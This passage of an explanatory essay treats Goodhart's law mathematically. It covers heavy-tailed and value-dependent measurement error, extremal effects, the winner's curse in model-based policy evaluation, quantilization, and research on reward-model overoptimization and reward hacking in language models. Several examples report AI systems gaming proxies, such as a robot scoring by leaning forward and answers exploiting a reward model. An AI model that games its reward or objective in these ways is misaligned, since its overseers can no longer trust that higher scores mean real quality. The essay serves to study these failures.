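If this likelihood ratio never falls as u rises, for every pair a and b, then a higher score always shifts belief towards higher true values, whatever the chooser's prior beliefs about the pool. Statisticians call this condition the monotone likelihood ratio property. For error independent of true value, it holds exactly when f is log-concave, meaning that the slope of log f never increases from left to right.

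Normal, uniform, exponential and logistic errors are log-concave. If error is standard normal and skill is either 0 or 1, each extra point of score multiplies the odds that skill is 1 by about 2.7. Cauchy, t, log-normal and power-law errors are not log-concave, and neither is the mixture of careful results and blunders. When errors are not log-concave, there is some pool in which a higher score implies a lower expected true value. In other pools, expected true value may still rise with every increase in score if true values are spread widely enough compared with the errors.

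### Weak and strong Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which score and true value are almost uncorrelated among the top scorers, from a strong form, in which they are negatively correlated. In the strong form, stricter selection does worse than milder selection, even if it never does worse than choosing at random.

The sign of the correlation depends on how far candidates overshoot the threshold. A candidate with true value g clears a threshold m only if the error is at least m − g. With exponential error, the average overshoot is the same however large that gap is, so the score carries no information about true value among those who pass. This produces the plateau described earlier for a true value between 0 and 1. With normal error, candidates who needed a large error overshoot by less, and the correlation stays positive.

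When the error follows a power law, candidates who need a larger error to pass a threshold also overshoot it by more on average. Suppose the error's density falls as x⁻⁴, so that errors above x average 1.5x. A candidate with true value 0 who clears a threshold of 10 has an average error of 15, and so an average score of 15. A candidate with true value 1 needs an error of only 9, so the error averages 13.5 and the score 14.5. Among those who pass, the worse candidate has the higher expected score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between true value and score among top scorers can fall to about −1/2 in cases like this, even when the error is very small overall.

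A measure can look very good before this happens. Suppose true value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error is always at least 0.01 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.01/x)^2.5. The correlation between score and true value in the whole pool is then 0.999.

| Threshold | Candidates accepted | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.74 |
| 1.003 | 1.4% | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 4,900 | 0.88 |
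| 1.5 | 1 in 66,000 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 in 28 million | 0.52 |

Selecting the top 1.4% works almost perfectly. With stricter selection the gains disappear, and at a threshold of 10 the accepted candidates are barely better than the pool's average of 0.5. Anyone who knew that true value can't exceed 1 would be suspicious of a score of 10, but in most real problems nobody knows the limit.

For heavier-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule of keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the pool, where ρ is the correlation in the whole pool. A correlation of 0.9 would justify keeping about the top half, and one of 0.99 the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the example above, the rule gives about 5%, while average true value peaks when the top 1.4% is kept, so the rule is cautious but reasonable. It is far too cautious when true value also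 has a fairly heavy tail. In one of their examples, where true value and error both follow power laws, harm begins only around the top one in four million.

Two of the paper's other results need correcting. It states that when the goal and the error both follow power laws, the correlation among top scorers eventually turns negative whenever the error has the heavier tail. But the constant in its formula has the stated sign only if the exponents differ by more than 1, which means the tails must differ by more than the linear factor that Thomas and Kwa require. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations for log-normal error and a bounded goal, average true value appears to rise, fall and then rise to a new high, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. The second rise can't last, because log-normal error is subexponential and a bounded goal has no tail, so by the first limit theorem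 the average must return to that of the pool.

### Better measurement under heavy tails

Averaging repeated tests helps when the noise is normal but not when it is Cauchy, because the average of any number of independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error. Requiring a moderate score on several tests works better. In the two-skill example, 89% of candidates who score above 1 on three independent tests are skilled, compared with 53% of those who score above 10 on one test. Taking the median of several results works for a similar reason, since one enormous error can't move it far.

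The tail of the error distribution is harder to measure. A hundred retests of ordinary candidates would give a good estimate of the typical error, but on average they would include only one of the large errors that ruined the careful test above. Retesting the highest scorers is much more efficient, because large errors are more common among them. If their second scores are no better than the second scores of candidates who did moderately well the first time, the threshold is already too high.

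### Top performers in music and at work

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in a 2012 paper that the most successful people may be less able, on average, than those just below them. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the paper's two models. In one, agents go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next more likely. Without this feedback, average skill rises linearly with the number of successes. With strong feedback, the agents with the most successes have lower average skill than those with somewhat fewer. Highly skilled agents already succeed most of the time, so feedback adds little to their totals. There are far more moderately skilled agents, and the lucky ones fill the top places. The other model uses random noise instead of feedback and gives a similar result when the noise is large.

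*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) gives a slightly different explanation, in which people differ less in merit than in how strongly feedback amplifies their early luck. An extreme result is therefore mainly a sign of strong amplification. This resembles the earlier comparison of a crude test with a careful one, except that the chooser can't see which candidates took the crude test. If each person's luck is normally distributed but varies much more for some people than for others, the group's errors have a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The errors in the feedback model aren't strictly independent of skill, however, because feedback does less for the most skilled.

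Liu and Tsay report evidence from the American pop charts that fits this account. Among 8,297 acts on the Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008, those that reached the top 20 had next singles that peaked, on average, no higher than 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. The next single is a suitable test because it is a fresh measurement, although the candidate is not unchanged. After a big hit, a label may release a weaker song from the same album because it expects the act's name to sell it, so the next single could do worse even if luck played no part in the hit.

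The best-known evidence about pay comes from Sweden, where *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched men's scores on a test taken at 18 or 19 for military service with their later pay. According to the paper's methods, as reported in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), the sample contained 59,387 Swedish-born men with 11 years of labour-market records centred on age 40. They took the test in 1971–1977 and 1980–1999, when at least 90% of each cohort enlisted. Scores ran from 1 to 9.

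Average ability rose strongly with pay over most of the range. Above about €60,000 a year, ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but less pronounced plateau. The top 1% includes only about 590 men, so the evidence for the final dip is weaker than the evidence for the plateau. Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute the pattern to family resources and to luck that compounds over a career.

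Several other explanations would fit the same data. The test measured cognitive ability and not motivation, social skill or creativity, so the "error" in pay as a measure of ability includes other talents that employers may be right to pay for. Ability might also stop affecting pay above some level, which would be an extremal effect. Finally, a nine-point scale can't separate the very able from the exceptionally able.

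The Finnish data weaken all of these explanations, because Finland's army also used a nine-point scale and its top earners show no plateau. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) studied Finnish men born between 1962 and 1974, whose earnings were also measured at ages 35 to 45. His strictest sample had 336,000 men, more than five times as many as the Swedish one. Below the top tenth of earners, the two countries look very similar. Within the top tenth, average ability in Finland rises more steeply than anywhere else in the earnings distribution. In the top percentile, 29% of the Finns had the highest possible test score, whereas in Sweden that share falls steeply above the 97th percentile.

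Terviö calls the difference a mystery. He suggests that the two countries' records may separate earnings from capital income differently, which could matter much more for top earners than for others, although leaving out entrepreneurial income made little difference in Finland. He also suggests that future top earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously. Swedes took it before service began, so the test included men who never served. But more than 85% of Finland's top tenth served and took the test, and the few who are missing would have to be very unusual for their inclusion to flatten the curve.

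Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then found almost the same pattern in Norway as in Finland, using more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top percentile of earners scored one standard deviation above median earners, and ability rose most steeply at the top.

The ordinary normal model predicts this steepness when the horizontal axis shows percentiles, because the top few percentiles cover a wide range of pay. With a correlation of about 0.375, the model puts the top percentile one standard deviation above the median in ability, and half of that rise occurs within the top tenth of earners. So the steepness doesn't by itself show that ability matters more among top earners. The abstract also reports that test scores vary less among top earners and that very low scores are almost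 absent. This is more informative, because people of every ability would be at the top if heavy-tailed luck filled those places.

The data from two of three neighbouring countries therefore roughly fit the case of normal noise, and the Swedish exception remains unexplained. These results don't show what happens at still higher incomes. The Finnish records replace every wage in the top percentile with that percentile's median, so they can't reveal a decline in ability among the top 0.1% of earners.

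## When the link between score and quality changes at the extremes

In the cases of noise examined so far, the same rule connected score to true value for both ordinary and extreme candidates, and winners disappointed because they had been lucky. In the extremal effect, the rule itself stops holding at the extremes. For example, over the usual range of doses, each extra milligram of a painkiller brings more relief, but a large enough dose stops the patient's breathing. If a doctor extrapolated from the usual range, measuring the dose a second time wouldn't correct the mistake, because noise didn't cause it.

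### Two ways the rule can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. In the first, which they call "model insufficiency", one relation holds everywhere, but people have replaced it with a simpler formula that is accurate only where they have data. Suppose that s units of fertilizer raise a field's yield by s − s³/100. Farmers who have tried at most 2 units will see a nearly straight line, because the second term never exceeds 0.08 in that range. But the gain peaks at about 5.8 units and disappears at 10, and with 12 units the field yields 5.3 less than it would with no fertilizer.

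The second route is a "change in regime", in which the relation itself changes beyond some point. Sometimes the measurement causes the change. If an instrument reads too low in winds beyond its design limits, the link between measured speed and damage changes there, although the wind behaves as before. In other cases, a different process takes over. Wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Wadlow's height is another example, since it came from a pituitary disorder and not from whatever makes most tall men tall.

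In Manheim and Garrabrant's equation for a change in regime, the goal equals the metric plus one constant up to a boundary, and the metric plus another constant above it. Suppose the boundary is at 10 and the constants are 0 and −5. A score of 10 then has a goal value of 10 and a score of 10.1 has a goal value of only 5.1, but any score above 15 has a higher goal value than every score up to the boundary. So a sudden drop in quality doesn't prove that even higher scores would be worse.

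The two routes require different kinds of evidence. Very precise measurements at low doses could in principle reveal the fertilizer's cubic term, because the same formula holds at every dose. But no amount of data on healthy basketball players would reveal what a pituitary disorder does to the legs.

### A boundary that ordinary data would not reveal

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant gives a mathematical example where score and true value follow a correlated normal distribution, but only points within some large distance of the origin are possible. For instance, let U and V be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier ellipse example, and allow only points within distance 4 of the origin.

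Without the boundary, the true value of a candidate with score u is normally distributed with mean 0.8u and standard deviation 0.6. The boundary cuts this distribution off at √(16 − u²). At a score of 2, the cutoff is 3.46, far above the mean of 1.6, so the boundary removes almost nothing. At a score of 3.5, the cutoff is 1.94, well below the original mean of 2.8, so the boundary removes most of the distribution. At a score of 4, the only possible true value is 0.

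| Score U | Expected V without the boundary | Expected V with the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| 3.5 | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| 3.8 | 3.04 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 0 |

Expected true value peaks at 2.08, at a score of about 2.9. In best-of-n selection, the winner's expected true value rises from 1.85 with 100 candidates to 2.03 with 1,000, then falls to 1.90 with 10,000. With a million candidates it is 1.44, roughly the same as with 20 candidates (about 1.45).

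Past records would show almost no sign of this change. The boundary removes only 0.3% of the original distribution and lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.79. About one candidate in 2,100 scores above 3, and one in 210,000 scores above 3.5. Someone with records of a thousand candidates would probably have none above 3, and would see true value rising steadily with score across the whole range of their data.

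The expected value falls to 0, the average of the pool, only because a circle centred on the origin has its rightmost point at V = 0. If the feasible region were shaped so that its rightmost point was at V = −2, extreme selection would do much worse than picking at random. Independent error can't cause selection to do this badly, however heavy its tail.

### An accurate model that recommends a worthless option

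Often the score is a prediction, as when a company fits a model to past data and picks the option with the highest predicted outcome. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which this method fails even without noise. The outcome depends on a treatment level t between 0 and 1. It rises linearly to its maximum at some level t₀, then falls linearly to zero at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited data, spread evenly over all levels, and fits a line through the origin. The best-fitting line has a slope of (1 + t₀)/2 times the maximum outcome.

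If the peak is at t₀ = 0.99 and the maximum is 100, the fitted line is 99.5t. It explains 96% of the variation in outcomes and is off by at most 1.5 over the first 99% of the range. But the line is highest at t = 1, so the analyst recommends that level and predicts an outcome of 99.5. The true outcome there is zero, while a level of 0.99 would have given 100. This error is a clear case of model insufficiency, and it doesn't show up in the average accuracy because it affects only 1% of the range.

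Sample splitting does not fix this error. If the analyst fit one line to half of the data to make the choice and another to the other half to evaluate it, the two lines would be identical, and the second would also predict 99.5. Splitting removes errors that differ by chance between the halves. This error comes from the shape of the formula, but the analyst could detect it by trying t = 1 once.

A more flexible model may not help either. In Bastani and colleagues' other example, people can live in one of two places, A or B. A person's outcome is b times some trait x, which averages zero, and the place makes no difference. Nearly everyone in the past data lived in B, so the data can't show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B. The analyst uses ridge regression, a standard method that keeps a model's coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. It splits the effect equally between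 the two explanations, so it predicts that the trait matters half as much in A as in B. The analyst therefore sends everyone with a below-average x to A and expects an average gain of about 0.2b per person. The true gain is zero. Although this model could have represented the truth exactly, a second large sample would lead to the same split and the same false gain.

To see how much this matters in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to American cities. Kirk Bansak and co-authors had earlier proposed predicting each refugee's chance of employment in each place and choosing the assignment with the highest predicted total employment. The simulation copied that setting, with 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees for training and 1,000 new ones to place. But in the simulation, each person and each location had a separate effect on employment, and no pairing did better or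 worse than those two effects implied. Every location was filled to capacity, so no assignment could raise expected employment.

The standard evaluation, which uses the model's own predictions, nevertheless showed gains of around 60% for boosted trees, the method used in the original proposal. Boosted trees add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains, though their errors were larger under other simulation settings. Published estimates for refugee matching range from 22% to 75%, so gains of that size can appear even when no real gain is possible.

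Some of the false gain from boosted trees is luck, because they readily fit noise. When Bastani and colleagues re-evaluated the assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the data, the false gain from boosted trees shrank but remained large. It did not shrink for the simplest model, a regression that could not represent the true relation. We would expect this if the boosted trees' error came partly from noise and the regression's error came mostly from its form. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 evaluated those gains with a model's predictions.

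If past assignments were random, the analyst can validly evaluate the new policy using real outcomes instead of predicted ones. The analyst looks only at refugees who happened to go where the policy would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. But with 43 locations, few refugees qualify, so the estimates are very noisy.

*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) applied this method and two variants to the real data. The original evaluation had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. The new estimates were 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points, and two of the three 95% confidence intervals included zero. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original result. They suggest that their models pulled predictions towards the average,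 and so may have understated the benefit of good matches.

Their best estimates support the original figure, and Bastani and colleagues had said that their simulation did not show the real policy to be ineffective. But the simplest of the three methods gave an interval from −0.4 to 28.8 points, which includes both zero and twice the original estimate. The original evaluation may have been right, but it was much less precise than it seemed.

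### When the error depends on true value

Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which selecting for high scores drives true value to its minimum because the error depends on true value. In its simplest version, true value V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it is never negative. The error X is 1 plus an exponential variable with mean 1/V, so candidates with lower true value tend to have larger errors.

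The derivation is short. For a candidate with true value v, the chance that the error exceeds a large number m is exp(−v(m − 1)). Candidates with true value v occur with density exp(−v). Multiplying the two gives

exp(−v) · exp(−v(m − 1)) = exp(−vm)

This is the shape of an exponential distribution with mean 1/m, so the average true value among candidates whose error exceeds m goes to zero as m rises. Selecting on the score U = V + X gives nearly the same result when the threshold is high, because true value has a light tail and almost every very high score comes from the error. At a threshold of 10, which about a tenth of candidates pass, average true value has fallen from 1 to 0.12. At a threshold of 100, which 1% pass, it is 0.01.

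In the general version, a parameter b sets the error's tail, and average true value falls like 1/m^(b−1) as the threshold m rises. A lighter tail, meaning a larger b, therefore makes average true value fall faster, as Majka and El-Mhamdi point out, but it also means that fewer candidates pass a given threshold. The fraction accepted also falls like 1/m^(b−1), and at high thresholds average true value is about equal to that fraction for any b. Keeping the top 1% therefore gives an average true value of about 0.01.

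This example requires both a heavy tail and a perverse link between quality and error, but selection can also fail under a much milder kind of dependence. In Thomas Kwa's counterexample, true value V is standard normal, and the noise is normal with mean zero at every level of V. Candidates with V between −1 and 1 get noise with a variance of 4, and everyone else gets a perfectly accurate score.

If all candidates had that noise, expected true value would be a fifth of the score and would grow without limit. When only middling candidates have it, expected true value stays bounded. An accurately measured candidate can pass a high threshold t only if V is above t, which is very rare for a standard normal variable. A middling candidate can pass with a large error, which is much more common because the error distribution is twice as wide. Nearly all the candidates who pass are therefore middling,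 and their expected true value is lower than if the best candidates' scores were noisy too.

The limit of E[V | U ≥ t] is 1, not 0 as Kwa stated. Within the noisy band, candidates with V near 1 need slightly less positive error than the others to pass, and at very high thresholds that small advantage determines who passes. The average peaks at about 0.74 near a threshold of 1, falls to 0.32 near 4, and recovers only to 0.57 by 10. Kwa's main point still holds, since expected true value stays bounded even though the noise has a light tail. In the fully independent case, selection works only because outstanding candidates can also have large positive errors.

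### Stopping early and choosing at random from the top

Because the link between score and value may fail at the extremes, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing an option with a high score, but not one so high that it comes from a very different domain from the one in which people learned the proxy. In the bounded example, that means stopping at roughly the best of 1,000. In practice, it is hard to know where to stop because the ordinary data contain no sign of the peak.

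Quantilization, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits the damage without requiring anyone to locate the peak. Her abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reprints, gives the example of an AI system tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people already consider fairly safe, such as those human traders take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a pure maximizer.

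Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee. Suppose each action has a hidden cost that the score leaves out, that this cost is never negative, and that it averages k over the base distribution. Choosing from the top fraction q makes any single action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Every action's contribution to the average cost therefore grows by at most that factor, and

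expected hidden cost ≤ k/q

With q = 0.01, the expected hidden harm is at most 100 times its ordinary average, even if the most harmful actions have the highest scores. Taylor proved that, if nothing more is known about the harm, no other way of choosing actions guarantees a lower limit on it for the same expected score.

Best-of-n selection obeys a similar bound. An action can win only if it appears among the n draws, so it is at most n times as likely as in the base distribution, and the expected hidden harm is at most nk. Taking the best of 100 is therefore about as safe as picking at random from the top 1%. But a quantilizer's bound doesn't loosen when someone generates more candidates. In the bounded example, a random pick from the top 1% has an expected true value of 1.95, whether the pool contains ten thousand candidates or a million.

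Quantilizing gives up the gains from harder selection whenever the proxy would have held up. Without the boundary, a random member of the top 1% averages 2.13, while the best of 10,000 averages 3.08. The bound also offers little reassurance when the hidden harm is catastrophic. If one action in a million from the base distribution would be a disaster, the probability that a random pick from the top 1% is disastrous could be as high as one in 10,000, and the risk accumulates with each use.

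Carey shows that the guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the score doesn't understate true value. If an action's hidden benefits have a known limit, a weaker guarantee still holds. If they have no limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because a few enormous hidden benefits in the base distribution could offset enormous hidden harms and make the average look harmless. If instead the hidden harms have a known limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or full optimization, and nothing in between does better.

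Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, using human play as the base distribution. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, although the real aim was to move forward without falling. Systems trained to maximize the score did badly on the real aim in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those, a pinball game, was the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee. The guarantee limits harm but does not promise improvement, and Carey's systems also had to learn the base distribution from a limited number of examples.

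### Two arguments for limiting optimization

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a principled limit on optimization. A trained model never fully satisfies its training objective, because it can't represent every function, its data are finite and its training is imperfect. The objective also never fully captures what the developer wants. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka's results imply that the effect of strong optimization on the true goal depends on the tail of these two errors combined. Because the developer can't write down the true goal, Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can know this tail or predict when further optimization will start to harm the true goal. They propose stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity.

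The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, because the bounded example shows that even a thousand accurate observations of the true goal may not reveal where the turn comes. The claim that serious harm is a "plausible default" is weaker. It extends theorems about particular distributions to AI training in general, and when error is independent of true value, selection can't do worse than chance whatever the tails look like. Developers also can't use the argument to choose a safety margin, because they would have to measure it from a breaking point that, by assumption, nobody can locate. They can still look for the turn as they go by checking the true goal directly on a sample of the options selected so far.

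Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, using a model in which a designer conveys preferences over outcomes through a proxy that can carry only a limited number of bits. A highly capable agent, which knows its environment perfectly, then picks the policy with the best outcome according to the proxy. Acting at random is fairly harmless in this model, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't bring about anything extreme. Competently pursuing an arbitrary goal is much worse, because most of the outcomes the agent could aim for are worthless to the designer.

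Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits that the proxy must carry for the agent to stay above a chosen safety threshold:

bits ≥ D/p

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required number is impractically large, because fully describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes in case the first ones are unattainable.

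The size of the bound depends heavily on these inputs. If the threshold is 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal is worth about 0.01, and p is one in a million, the bound is only about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. It becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare or p is far smaller. The theorem also assumes that the agent can infer nothing about one outcome's value from another's, whereas real proxies are useful because they generalize from examples. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms to later work.

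The paper's more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that gains from a higher proxy reward but is penalized for moving away from a harmless base policy. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some positive amount of optimization will make the agent do better, on average, than the best uninformed policy. The theorem requires only a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value.

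When optimization is very weak, the true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward among the base policies. If the two are positively correlated there, the first small step must increase the true reward. But this only shows that some gain is possible. It doesn't show how large the gain is or whether the proxy a developer actually has is a good one. The correlation among ordinary policies also can't be used to predict how far the agent can safely go.

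Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an agent also limits the good it can do. They suggest instead updating the proxy continually while the agent works, with the designer reacting to what it does and the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer would then judge outcomes that selection has actually reached, which the original data did not cover. This helps only if the designer can recognize a bad outcome and if people can still correct the first one.

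## What happens when AI outputs are selected by a reward model

AI developers can't ask a person to judge every answer a chatbot might give, so they pay people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which one a person would prefer. The reward model can then score any new answer. Its score is the proxy U, and the answer's real quality is the true value V.

Developers mainly use these scores in two ways. One is best-of-n selection among a language model's answers to a prompt. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer adjusts the language model in many small steps so that its answers score higher. By 2022, developers had often seen answers get worse when they optimized too heavily with either method, but measuring this effect carefully was expensive because it required many new human judgements.

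Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the people with another reward model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true value. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, and measured the gold scores of the results. They set the average gold score of the base model, the language model before optimization, to zero.

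### KL divergence as a measure of selection strength

The number of candidates in best-of-n selection can't be compared directly with the number of training steps in reinforcement learning, so Gao and colleagues used a common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the base model's. It is the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed, averaged over the new distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

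For best-of-n selection, the calculation is short. Rank all the answers the base model could write by score, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The base model's answers are spread evenly over this range, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 10, the KL divergence is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, and with n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. Gao and colleagues plot their results against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is 1.18 for n = 10 and 2.43 for n = 1,000. Increasing the number of candidates a hundredfold therefore only about doubles d.

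KL measures how much the answers have changed, whether or not the change was useful. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection to produce the same improvement or the same harm. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure within one method but a bad way to compare methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

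### The rise and fall of true value

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two simple formulas fit the gold scores:

- Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast true value rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where it predicted the gold scores well.

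The paper's formulas give the positions of the peaks, which it plots but doesn't list. For best-of-n selection, true value peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the base model's average at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. If the peak is at n = 10, the gains are gone by about n = 740, and if it is at n = 1,000, they are gone by about n = 50 billion. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gains are gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

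Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true value held up better under strong selection. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. A language model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers before selection than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

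Individual prompts don't follow the average curve. One prompt was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

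The gold model therefore rated the pothole answer above the correct one, which shows the main weakness of the design. A gold model has errors of its own, and any answer that exploits them counts as an improvement in the experiment. If the proxies share some of those errors, as seems likely for models with the same architecture, human readers would see a decline sooner than the experiment suggests. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that reward models are probably correlated and that people's labels also differ from what they really want. They excluded adversarial effects because they judged their language models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger language models.

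### Is the downturn regressional or extremal?

Using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores as a regressional effect and attribute the β term in their formulas mostly to extremal effects.

The normal-noise model supports the first interpretation. The winner's true value there is proportional to the expected maximum of n normal draws, which is between 1.30 and 1.34 times d for every n from 10 to 10,000. True value therefore rises almost linearly with d, and there is no β term. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the winner's score rises by about 1.65 per unit of d and its true value by about 1.06.

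But a reward model gives the same answer the same score each time, so scoring it again doesn't reduce the error as it would with ordinary random noise. Gao and colleagues also note that a proxy might reward a feature that accompanies quality, such as length, and that this would look just like a regressional effect in their data.

The case for the second interpretation is incomplete. Gao and colleagues prove that normally distributed noise can't make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises, so something else must cause the fall. But they don't rule out heavy-tailed error that is independent of true value. Such error can also make the gold score peak and then fall, and it would still count as regressional.

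*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were approximately normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. The results for Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

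A sample of 16,000 would probably miss a problem that affects one answer in a million, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found scored only about 2.6 points above the chatbot's average. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, as much as taking the best of 1.7 million answers. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, which would not cause a downturn if they were independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues therefore think the errors in Gao's experiment depended on true value, though they concede that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

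A more decisive test is whether selection makes answers worse than the base model's. If it does, the error must depend on true value, because selection can't do worse than chance when error is independent, as shown earlier.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, provide such a test. They gave mathematics and science questions to several language models, generated about 20,000 answers to each question, and selected the best of 8,192 using four reward models. Because each answer is either right or wrong, no gold model is needed. These are some of the percentage changes in accuracy, relative to the base model:

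| Language model and test | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, school mathematics | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Llama-3-3B, school mathematics | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, harder mathematics | −20.1 | +47.5 | +133.1 | +102.1 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, accuracy ended below the base model's in nine of eleven combinations of language model and test. Some of these drops are within the margin of error, but Mistral's 12.1% drop is about six times its margin. With the other three reward models, accuracy improved in every combination.

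OASST learned from ratings of general conversation, so its failure at mathematics doesn't prove that Gao's proxies failed in the same way. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison, because its small proxies were also trained on a gold model's labels. With some of them, true value fell as soon as n rose above 1, which independent error can't cause either.

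Selection can do this much damage even when all the scores are normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (October 2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones, and shows that wrong answers can win if their scores vary more. Suppose half the answers are correct, and their scores have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

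| Threshold | Answers accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 6% |

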